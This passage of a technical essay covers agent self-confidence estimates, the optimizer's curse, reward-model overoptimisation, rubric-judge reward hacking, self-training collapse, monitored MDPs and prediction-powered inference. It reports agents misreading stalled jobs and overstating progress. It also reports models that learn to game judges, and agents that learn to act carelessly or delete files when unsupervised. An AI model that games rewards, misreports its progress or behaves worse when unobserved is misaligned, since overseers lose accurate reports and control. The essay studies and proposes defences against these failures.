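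The study is a small pilot with one agent model, and Park and Choi chose how the simulated visitors respond, so the sizes of the effects mean little. A measured outcome can also be too narrow. For example, sign-ups rose when the agent removed email verification, but a real business might have gained only fake accounts.

Even a measurement doesn't help if the agent explains it away. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) studied transcripts of agents that tried to improve on published methods in AI research. One agent kept waiting for a training job that had crashed. The job's log file had stopped changing at 12:57. Between 20:46 and 22:13, the agent checked the file six times and saw the same timestamp and the same size of 10,682 bytes. It noticed that the time was "stuck" but supposed that the computer was holding back output.

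Another agent wrote that its system was "in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the method it was trying to beat. Its optimistic statements followed changes to the code or the start of a new job, not results. A third agent made the opposite mistake when it saw empty logs from three jobs, concluded that they had failed, and cancelled them after 52 minutes. These cases were selected from more than 35 runs, so they don't show how common the errors are.

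Software should therefore decide whether a loop continues by checking whether a measured value has changed since the last round. The value must be one that stops changing when the work stops, such as the number of completed training steps. The crashed job's log was a good signal, but the agent misread it. Heavy processor use is a poor signal because a job stuck in an endless loop also produces it. After a fixed number of rounds without change, the software should stop the loop or call a person, whatever the agent predicts. The limit has to allow for slow starts, or the software will cancel healthy jobs, as the third agent did.

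### Calling a person

Self-estimates are more useful for deciding which tasks a person should look at, because a ranking can help even if it is far from perfect. Suppose an agent reports 100 finished tasks, ten of them are false completions, and a person has time to check 20. If the scores of good and bad results follow normal distributions with equal spread, checking the 20 lowest-rated results finds:

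| AUROC of the scores | False completions found, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (random choice) | 2 |
| 0.55 | 2.5 |
| 0.64 | 3.5 |
| 0.84 | 6.4 |

Kaddour and colleagues' results suggest asking for the estimate before the work starts. Agents that saw only the task and the existing code ranked outcomes slightly better than agents that reviewed the finished patch. The AUROCs were 0.62 versus 0.58 for GPT, 0.53 versus 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.64 versus 0.55 for Claude, though none of these differences is significant on its own. The researchers suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it couldn't look up the name of a browser setting. The reviewing agent saw a tidy patch and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

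Estimates made partway through a task were poor predictors of whether it would succeed. The researchers asked for them after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Claude's average fell from 58% to 37% and then 17%, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. A falling estimate was not a useful warning, because the averages for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other. Claude's estimates fell slightly further in successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38. At the halfway point, Claude's average estimate was only 10 points too high, but its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. Stopping every run with a low estimate would have discarded good patches along with bad ones. Gemini was a partial exception, with an AUROC of 0.64 from the halfway point on.

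Training can improve the ranking. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state its confidence $c$ at every step and rewarded it according to how the whole attempt ended:

$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent scores highest on average by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, an agent that states 30% scores 0.79 on average, while one that states 90% scores 0.43.

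In recorded runs from two text games and a simulated shop, training raised the AUROC of the confidence scores from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Part of this gain came from simple cues. A formula that used only the step number and output length reached 0.79–0.86 and beat the trained scores in both games. After Hathidara removed the influence of those cues, the trained scores still reached 0.63–0.81, while the untrained scores were near chance.

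The trained agent was good at recognising from its first step which tasks it would fail, but much worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Its confidence is therefore a better basis for handing over hard tasks at the start than for abandoning attempts midway.

An engineer with access to the model's internals doesn't have to rely on its stated confidence. Mammen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of three small coding models when they chose an action. Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84 across nine combinations of model and task, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for the models' output probabilities. Advani found that even classifiers based on word counts can detect false completions reliably within one benchmark. All these methods need past runs with known outcomes, and a classifier trained on one kind of task may not work on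 another. Giving the agent more information about its task can also help. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents overestimated their own scores on average, but those with more information did so less.

Before using an agent's scores to order a review queue, the owner should measure their AUROC on the kind of task the agent does. If the owner also wants to use the scores to decide when an agent gives up, the test should compare successful and failed attempts at the same task. The owner should still check highly rated results when an error would have serious consequences. Even at an AUROC of 0.84, the person in the example misses three or four of the ten false completions because the agent rated them highly.

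## Check whether the agent is selecting for the errors of predicted feedback

If an owner accepts only the results an agent rates highest, those results will tend to fall short of their ratings, even when the ratings are right on average. This is because choosing the highest ratings selects for work the predictor happened to overrate as well as for good work.

Predicted feedback, such as an estimated reward or rating, determines which action the agent prefers, so the agent ends up searching for whatever the predictor overrates. A more thorough search finds more of it. A predicted position doesn't have this problem, because a car in a tunnel doesn't tend to steer towards places where its dead reckoning is wrong.

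### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. Suppose several options all have a true value of zero, and a predictor scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the highest score:

| Number of equally good options | Average score of the one picked |
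|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Since every option is worth zero, the highest-scoring option's predicted score is entirely overestimate. On average, this overestimate is at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ for $N$ options, a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses. It grows slowly as $N$ increases, but without limit. The predictor is unbiased across all the options, but its errors are nearly all positive for the ones that score highest.

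When the options are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the agent picks, but harm can come from comparing the winner's predicted score with a measured value. Suppose a shop's current sign-up page has a measured value of 1, and an agent writes ten new versions that are all worth 0. The highest predicted score among the ten is above 1 in 82% of cases, so the agent will usually replace the current page with a worse one.

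The overrating shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. With three options one standard deviation apart, the agent overrates its pick by 0.54 on average and picks the best option 73% of the time, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The original paper gave the overrating as 0.22 and 0.00 because of a simulation error.) The agent therefore has the most reason to suspect overrating when many options are close in value.

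Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each score towards what the agent would have expected before seeing it. If true values have mean $m$ and variance $V$, and the predictor's error has variance $W$, the best estimate after seeing a score $\hat{r}$ is

$$m + \frac{V}{V+W}\,(\hat{r}-m)$$

When the true values and the prediction errors have equal variance, the agent should expect an option's true value to be half as far from the mean as its score. With $m=0$ and $V=W=1$, the highest-scoring of 100 options has an average score of 3.55 and an average true value of 1.77.

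Shrinking every score by the same fraction corrects the agent's expectations but doesn't change the ranking. When some scores are less reliable than others, they shrink more, which can change the agent's choice. Let $m=0$ and $V=1$, and suppose one option scores 3 with an error variance of $W=4$ and another scores 2 with $W=0.25$. The first score shrinks to 0.6 and the second to 1.6, so the agent should take the second option. The calculation takes little computing, but estimating $m$, $V$ and $W$ requires measuring how some past options turned out.

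### When a wider search makes the result worse

In the model above, a higher score always means a higher true value on average, so a wider search never hurts. It can hurt when the largest errors belong to bad options. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a question:

| Answer | How often the model writes it | True quality | Predicted score |
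|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The predictor is useful on ordinary output, where it correctly prefers A to B. But it gives its highest score to C, the worst answer. If an agent generates $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-N, the averages come out as follows:

| Answers generated | Predicted score | True quality |
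|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The agent mostly replaces B with A at first, then mostly replaces A with C. By 20 answers, it does slightly worse than if it hadn't selected at all. An agent that watches only the predicted score would miss this decline, because that score rises throughout.

A large error can be harmless, because the harm depends on which options the error favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a predictor that adds the same constant to every score still ranks the options perfectly. With a flawed predictor, quality doesn't always peak and then fall; it can also rise throughout or decline from the start.

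### Training against a reward model

Selection also happens during training. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then adjust a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far this can go before it makes the answers worse. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against a small model and checked the results with the gold one.

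They measured optimisation by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-N it is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. With $d$ as its square root, these curves fitted the true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{training}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly errors reduce it. For best-of-N, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, quality would peak at about 1,400 answers and the gain would be gone at about 200 billion. Training moves the model much further from where it started than best-of-N does, so it is easier to overshoot the peak with training.

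Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More labels also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The experiment doesn't measure errors that arise where the labels themselves differ from what people want. In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the training curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

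### Newer judges and simulators

Many developers now use a language model to judge answers against a list of criteria, called a rubric. The reward is the share of criteria the judge marks as met. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models this score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. In these terms, reward hacking means that training raises the bias while true quality stalls or falls.

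Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps they looked at the criteria the judge had newly ticked and asked three frontier models whether the answers really met them. The share that all three rejected changed as follows:

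| Judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the majority of the three on 82.9% of medical criteria, and only 10.3% of its verdicts were wrong ticks. These figures aren't directly comparable with the share of later gains that were false, because the denominators differ. Still, an owner who had seen only the first test would have had little reason to expect most of the later gains to be false. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

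A better judge doesn't fix a bad rubric. With the stronger judge, graders who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but those who rated the answers as a whole preferred the original. The trained model covered more points, but its answers had become less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and the rubric mostly rewarded answers for what they included.

Training can also do damage from the start. In the legal-reasoning experiment of *Better Call Reward* (2026), accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while the predicted reward rose. By the end of training, on a set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

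Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, studied a simulated robot that proposes several movements, predicts the outcome of each, and carries out the one with the best score for progress and safety. They put known errors into the predictor, such as random noise of 10 centimetres in the position of objects. Averaged over 60 tasks and three kinds of error, considering 75 movements was still better than taking the first one:

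| | One movement | Best of 75, faulty predictor | Best of 75, perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Safety rule broken | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

The faulty predictor produced about half the possible gain in safe completion but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. Performance on some tasks got much worse. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda, completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose that example because it shows the effect, and each percentage comes from ten attempts.

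A safety filter that relies on predictions can let through more unsafe movements as the number of candidates grows. Khattar and colleagues tried a rule that picks the movement with the most progress among those predicted to be safe. On the same recorded decisions, the number of unsafe movements it let through rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. The predictor had wrongly classified all of these movements as safe, so no rule based on its output could have removed them.

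### Measure what the agent selected

To detect selection for errors, the owner has to measure options the agent picked, not a random sample of all options. In the three-answer example, a random sample of 50 answers would contain C about once, and the predictor would look accurate. If the agent had instead picked each of the 50 answers as the best of 100 by predicted score, about 43 would be C.

The owner should repeat the measurement at several levels of selection, for example with 1, 5, 25 and 125 candidates, or at several points during training. If the predicted score keeps rising while the measured value levels off or falls, the agent is selecting for prediction errors. About 200 measured results at each level are enough to detect a drop of 0.2 standard deviations at two standard errors.

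When real measurements are impractical, a second judge can stand in for them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 training steps. A widening gap between the judges' scores indicates hacking, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. The second judge's scores are still predictions, and it will miss any error it shares with the first. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues' strict graders shared the rubric, so they missed what it left out.

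### Rewards from the model's own agreement

Some training methods use no outside feedback. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter maths model answer each problem 32 times, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded the attempts that agreed with it. This works at first because a model's most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. The model's accuracy on unseen tests peaked at about double its level before training. On two of three training sets, this peak matched the accuracy reached by training on the true answers.

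On the third and hardest set, which had 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text and gave the same final answer to almost every problem. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained this way reasoned correctly and then answered "0".

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what happens on a single problem. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that give the most common answer. If training ran to completion on that reward, the share would become

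$$p' = \frac{cp}{cp + 1 - p}$$

where the constant $c$ is larger than 1 and depends on how strongly the training holds the model back from changing. This multiplies the odds of the most common answer by $c$. Suppose that 40% of attempts give a wrong answer, 35% the right one and 25% something else, and that $c=2$. After five rounds, 95.5% of attempts give the wrong answer and 2.6% the right one. Real training steps go only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. Whatever led at the start wins, and the model gets more confident whether it is right or wrong.

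That doesn't yet explain why the model gives one answer to every problem. The full sequence seems to be this:

1. On problems where the leading answer is right, training makes the model more reliable, and some of that carries over to other problems.
2. On problems where it is wrong, training entrenches the error, and the reward goes up just as much.
3. Once nearly all attempts at a problem agree, they all earn the same reward, and the problem teaches the model nothing more.
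4. New problems keep arriving on which the attempts disagree. Each one rewards agreement in general.
5. The surest way to agree with oneself is to give a fixed answer without reading the problem. When the model hits on this, its reward goes to the maximum and its accuracy collapses.

The seller that charged $8 was in a similar position, because its own actions produced the data that confirmed its forecasts. Unlike the seller, which only failed to learn, this model loses skills it had.

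The effect of training set size supports the fourth step. He et al. trained a small model for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. It even improved on other tests after training on 32 problems whose leading answers were nearly all wrong. With many problems, better settings only postponed the collapse, to about 1,000 steps at most. They also tried four rewards based on the model's confidence in its own text, which failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, and rewarding certainty about each word led to repetition.

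Other models and tasks show the same fragility. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in maths stayed stable during prolonged training on its own majority answers. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that rewarding a model's confidence helps early on but later risks reinforcing wrong solutions.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, object that judging the method one problem at a time makes it look worse than it is. A training step combines hundreds of problems, and each contributes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong labels do damage only if they push in a common direction. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, the wrong labels cancel part of the effect of the right ones, so the expected step has the same direction but is $1-2\varepsilon$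 times as long.

They tested this by changing the labels on a fixed set of answers and comparing the resulting training step with the correct one. A score of 1 means that the two point the same way:

| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Agreement with the correct step |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, some flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| True labels, some flipped by a rule about length | 20% | 0.29 |
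| True labels, some flipped by a rule about length | 31% | −0.13 |
| The model's majority answer | 7.5% | 1.00 |

The score is an estimate, so it can slightly exceed 1. A predictor with random errors on a fifth of its labels is harmless here, while one that is wrong just as often but always favours short answers ruins the training. So an owner can't judge from the error rate alone whether a predictor is safe to train on.

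This is compatible with the collapse, because a model that gives every problem the same answer makes errors that are not random. Wilson and colleagues' training runs lasted only 20 steps, well short of the point where Shafayat and colleagues saw problems. Even in that time, true labels helped more, raising the accuracy of the majority answer on a maths test from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with only 77.2% for the model's own labels.

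### What the remedies cost

**Penalising uncertainty.** A pessimistic agent subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each score before comparing them. In the three-answer example, C is rare, so a predictor trained on 100 rated answers has seen it about twice. Subtracting just over 0.02 more from C's score than from A's puts A ahead. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that plain best-of-N suffers from reward hacking when $N$ is large, and that a pessimistic method designed for the paper does not get worse as $N$ grows. However, a pessimistic agent also rejects unfamiliar options that are good. It has to estimate the allowance, too, and a predictor may be most confident where it is wrong. The agent may also never try the option that would prove it wrong, like the worst-case planner that stopped measuring.

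Instead of always taking the option with the top score, the agent can pick options at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely. In Khattar and colleagues' experiment, this raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% for one kind of error and from 47.8% to 52.2% for another, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% for noisy positions. The best degree of randomness differed across the three cases, and finding it requires measured results. Too much randomness lost most of the predictor's benefit.

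**Staying close to known behaviour.** Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its original distribution of answers. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping early and didn't raise the quality the model could reach at a given distance from that distribution. An owner who can measure when quality peaks can stop there. Shafayat and colleagues did this for self-training, using known answers to the 1% of their problems (about 174) that they had held back.

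How far to go depends on how much real feedback the predictor has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a ceiling for a simplified model. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If $p$ is 1%, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3 standard deviations, and moving beyond $K = 5.3$, or best-of-550, can't raise that ceiling. A million comparisons raise it to 4.5. A hundred times as much feedback therefore buys about a third more.

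In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 95 to 99% of the variation in the best gain, although $\ln M$ did about as well for the smallest reward model. A large reward model again stood in for people. Nobody knows $p$ for a real task, so the formula is more useful for its shape than for setting an exact limit.

An owner can collect new feedback on the model's current answers and retrain the predictor on it, which puts measurements where selection has concentrated the errors. In the three-answer example, a few honest ratings of C would end the problem. By Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the training into $k$ rounds with a new reward model for each adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final reward, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from four to eight. Simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) roughly agree.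 Overoptimisation shrank with each round, but the gains began to level off after three. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust choice, though it left less room to improve.

In self-training, a substitute that takes little compute is to collect the majority answers from the original model once and never update them. The model can then no longer raise its reward by changing what counts as correct. Shafayat and colleagues found that this kept training stable and reduced accuracy only slightly. Wilson and colleagues had less favourable results: labels from the frozen model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced far less of the correct training step, perhaps because their errors no longer varied as the model changed. Neither compromise is necessary where a program can check the answers, as with code or formal proofs.

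### Rewards the agent sees only sometimes

An agent may get real feedback on some actions and none on others, for example when a supervisor goes home or a customer doesn't leave a rating. Parisi and colleagues modeled this in 2024 as a monitored Markov decision process. Every action earns a reward as usual, but a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it. The agent may be able to influence the monitor, for example by paying for an inspection. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) notes that the agent may know its state exactly but not its reward, which makes this different from the problem of a hidden state.

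Counting a missing reward as zero is a mistake. In an example from *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a supervisor who gives the rewards leaves the room. The task hasn't changed, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. Suppose careful work earns a reward of 1, minus 0.3 for the effort. An agent that counts unseen rewards as zero values careful work at 0.7 when supervised and −0.3 when unsupervised, so it learns to stop working carefully when the supervisor is away. If the supervisor deducts 10 for a deleted file, the same agent learns that deleting files has no penalty when it is unsupervised.

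When nobody is watching, the agent should estimate the reward it would have received if somebody had been, using the times when somebody was. This works if whether somebody is watching is unrelated to the quality of the work. If mainly unhappy customers leave ratings, the ratings the agent sees are lower than those the other customers would have given, so it also needs ratings from customers chosen at random.

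Optimism, a standard way to make agents explore, fails here. An optimistic agent assumes that anything untried is excellent, tries it, and corrects the assumption from the result. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a world with a small coin and a large one, in which the agent sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button that turns the monitor on. Being monitored carries a small penalty. The optimistic agent assumes that both coins are worth the maximum and takes the small one because it is nearer. It sees no reward that could correct this assumption, so it takes the small coin every time. To find the better coin, it must first press the button, which looks like a pure loss. Pressing the button is worthwhile if its measuring value, worked out as in the parcel example, exceeds the penalty.

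Some actions have rewards that the agent can never observe, so it can't learn from experience whether those actions are good or terrible. Assuming the lowest plausible reward is cautious, because the agent will then avoid such an action when it has an alternative whose reward it can check. If it has no such alternative, the owner has to specify what the action is worth.

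## Correct imputed values with a sample of measured ones

An agent that estimates the rewards it couldn't see ends up with a record that mixes measured and imputed values. Many data sets that guide decisions are now like this. A language model labels documents that nobody has read, a program fills the gaps in a sensor's log, or a judge's scores replace test results. If the decision depends on an average, the data's owner can correct that average by measuring a fairly small random sample.

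### How plain substitution goes wrong

Suppose an analyst has satisfaction ratings from 300 of 1,000 customers and uses a model to fill in the other 700. In truth, 800 of the customers are satisfied and 200 are not, but only 25% of the satisfied customers reply, compared with 50% of the unhappy ones. The analyst therefore receives 200 good ratings and 100 bad ones. A model trained on these ratings, with no other information about the customers, will predict that 67% of the other 700 are satisfied, when the true figure is 86%. In the completed data set, overall satisfaction is 67% instead of 80%.

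More customers wouldn't help. With 100,000 of them and the same reply rates, the estimate would still be 67% and would only look more certain. If the analyst counts every value as measured, the 95% interval runs from 64 to 70% with 1,000 customers and from 66.4 to 67.0% with 100,000. Even the wider interval based on only the 300 real replies, 61 to 72%, misses the true value.

The model can predict missing answers more accurately if a recorded fact explains who replies. If unhappy customers reply more often only because late deliveries make people both unhappy and more likely to reply, a model given the delivery times can fill the gaps correctly. There may be no such fact for a temperature sensor that cuts out above 80 degrees. Its readings are all below 80, so a model trained on them will fill the gaps with values that are too low.

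A judge's errors can reverse a comparison, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions itself, gets 80 right, and marks any different answer as wrong. One system gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and another gets the same 80 plus 15 more. The first system's true score is 85% and the second's is 95%, but the judge gives them 95% and 85%, because it marks each additional correct answer as wrong.

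A vote among several judges removes only the errors they don't share. The formula in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) implies that a majority of three judges that are each right 80% of the time is right 90% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 82% if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Stronger judges are less biased, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers it compared swapped places.

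Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often imputed labels lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as identifying the political leaning of a text, and tested 2,361 hypotheses with the resulting labels. The best models' labels led to a different conclusion than human labels for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest models' labels did for about half. Most errors were missed effects. But where the human labels showed no effect, uncorrected tests on the models' labels found one 30 to 38% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. Tests on just 100 human labels found an effect in about 10% of these cases.

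These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be lower now. Tasks on which people agreed with one another were no safer, so an owner can't infer from such agreement that a model will label a task well.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use a large number of predictions without inheriting their bias. The owner averages all the predictions, measures a random sample, and adds the average error found there. With $N$ predictions $f(\tilde{x}_i)$ and $n$ further cases that have both a prediction $f(x_j)$ and a measurement $y_j$, the estimate is

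$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j - f(x_j)\big)$$

For example, suppose a support agent has answered about 20,000 requests and a judge marks 56% of them as solved. The company draws 200 more at random and has people check them. The judge marked 116 of these as solved, but the people find that 17 of the 116 were not solved and that 4 of the other 84 were. The judge's count is therefore 13 too high, which is 6.5% of the 200 requests. Subtracting 6.5 percentage points from 56% gives a corrected estimate of 49.5%.

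People found 103 of the 200 solved, so the checks alone would have given 51.5%. The corrected figure is lower because the judge marked 58% of the sample as solved but only 56% of the rest, which suggests that the sample had a slightly higher share of successes.

The outcomes have a variance of about 0.25 and the judge's errors a variance of about 0.10, which gives these standard errors:

$$\text{checks alone: } \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{200}} \approx 0.035 \qquad \text{corrected: } \sqrt{\frac{0.10}{200} + \frac{0.25}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.023$$

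The 95% interval shrinks from plus or minus 6.9 points to plus or minus 4.4. Using checks alone, the company would need about 490 to get the same precision. An analyst who treated the judge's verdicts as measurements would report 56%, plus or minus 0.7 points.

The estimate stays unbiased however bad the judge is, because a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the judge's average error. Inaccurate predictions can still make the estimate less precise. A judge that is wrong on 40% of requests, equally often in each direction, has an error variance of 0.40 and raises the standard error to 0.045. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying every prediction by a weight that depends on how well predictions track outcomes. For this judge, the best weight is about 0.2, which brings the standard error just below that of the checks alone.

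The sample has to be drawn at random from the same population as the other cases. The 300 customers who chose to reply aren't a random sample, so the analyst would have to pick some customers at random and keep calling until they answered. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also stresses that the predictor must not have been trained on the sample. A judge trained on the 200 checks would fit those requests better than the others, so its errors on them would understate its bias.

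Even then, the correction repairs only the average. The company learns that about half the requests remain unsolved, but not which ones.

Corrected intervals are also wider than the falsely narrow ones they replace, so they miss more real effects. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, corrections of this kind cut false findings to about 5%, but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. On average, 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%. In large samples a well-tuned correction shouldn't do worse than the human labels alone, so the corrections may have done worse here because a small sample gives a poor estimate of the right weight.

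### What another policy would have earned

The same correction can estimate what an agent would earn if it acted differently. Past data are a poor guide because they contain too few of the actions the new policy would take. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine a model of the rewards with a model of how the old policy chose its actions. Let $\hat{r}$ be the predicted reward, $\pi(x_i)$ the new policy's action in case $i$, and $p_i$ the probability that the old policy would take the action $a_i$ it did take. The estimated reward per case is

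$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{r}(x_i,\pi(x_i)) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_i=\pi(x_i)\}}{p_i}\big(r_i-\hat{r}(x_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the old policy happened to take the new policy's action and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent has handled 1,000 complaints and offered a discount in a random 10% of them. The company wants to know what it would earn by always offering a discount, and its reward model predicts $6 per complaint. In the 100 cases with a discount, actual earnings were $1 below the prediction on average. Each of those cases represents ten complaints, so the correction is −$1 per complaint and the corrected estimate is $5.

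The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right if either the reward model or the probabilities are right. If the reward model is right, its errors average zero, so wrong weights hardly change the estimate. If the probabilities are right, the correction removes the reward model's bias. A company that wrongly believed the discount rate had been 20% would give each case half the proper weight and arrive at $5.50, which is wrong because both the reward model and the probabilities are wrong. Prediction-powered inference is the simplest version, in which every case has the same known chance of being checked.

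An agent that never offered a discount leaves nothing to correct with, and the estimate then depends entirely on the reward model.

### How many measurements a judge can save

In the support example, 200 checks did the work of about 490. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a saving can't exceed a factor of two when the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges. Their theorem assumes that:

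- the true score of each answer is either right or wrong, and so is the judge's verdict;
- the measured answers are a uniform random sample, with any number of further verdicts available;
- the method of estimation is unbiased;
- the judge agrees with the true score at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right.

If $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts and true scores, no method can multiply the effective number of measurements by more than $1/(1-\rho^2)$. Under the last assumption, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the factor is at most two.

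Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge gives the wrong verdict on 10 of them. The saving depends on which 10:

| The judge's errors per 100 answers | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|
| Approves 10 wrong answers | 1.0 |
| Approves 5 wrong answers and rejects 5 right ones | 1.25 |
| Rejects 10 right answers | 1.8 |

The first judge approves everything, so its verdicts carry no information even though 90% of them are correct. The third rejects every wrong answer, along with one right answer for each wrong one. People then only need to estimate what share of its rejections are mistaken. Half of them are, which gives a variance of 0.25 among the rejected answers, but those are only a fifth of the total. The remaining variance is therefore 0.05, compared with 0.09 without the judge, a reduction by a factor of 1.8. For a judge like this, the factor approaches two as the system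 approaches perfection.

The limit doesn't apply to the support example because the judge agreed with people on 89.5% of requests, while the agent solved only about half. If the agent solved 90%, the same judge could at best halve the number of checks. Dorner and colleagues also show that if the judge makes a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many mistakes as the system, prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of checks by at most a factor of $2/\varepsilon$. For a judge that makes half as many mistakes, the maximum reduction is a factor of four.

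The experiments used models from 2024 on a multiple-choice test of knowledge and a comparison of chatbots. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when the best models judged a much weaker one, and was often well below two. Letting the judge give a probability helped a little. The limit doesn't apply where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where a specialised evaluator has plenty of training data.

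### Simulated users

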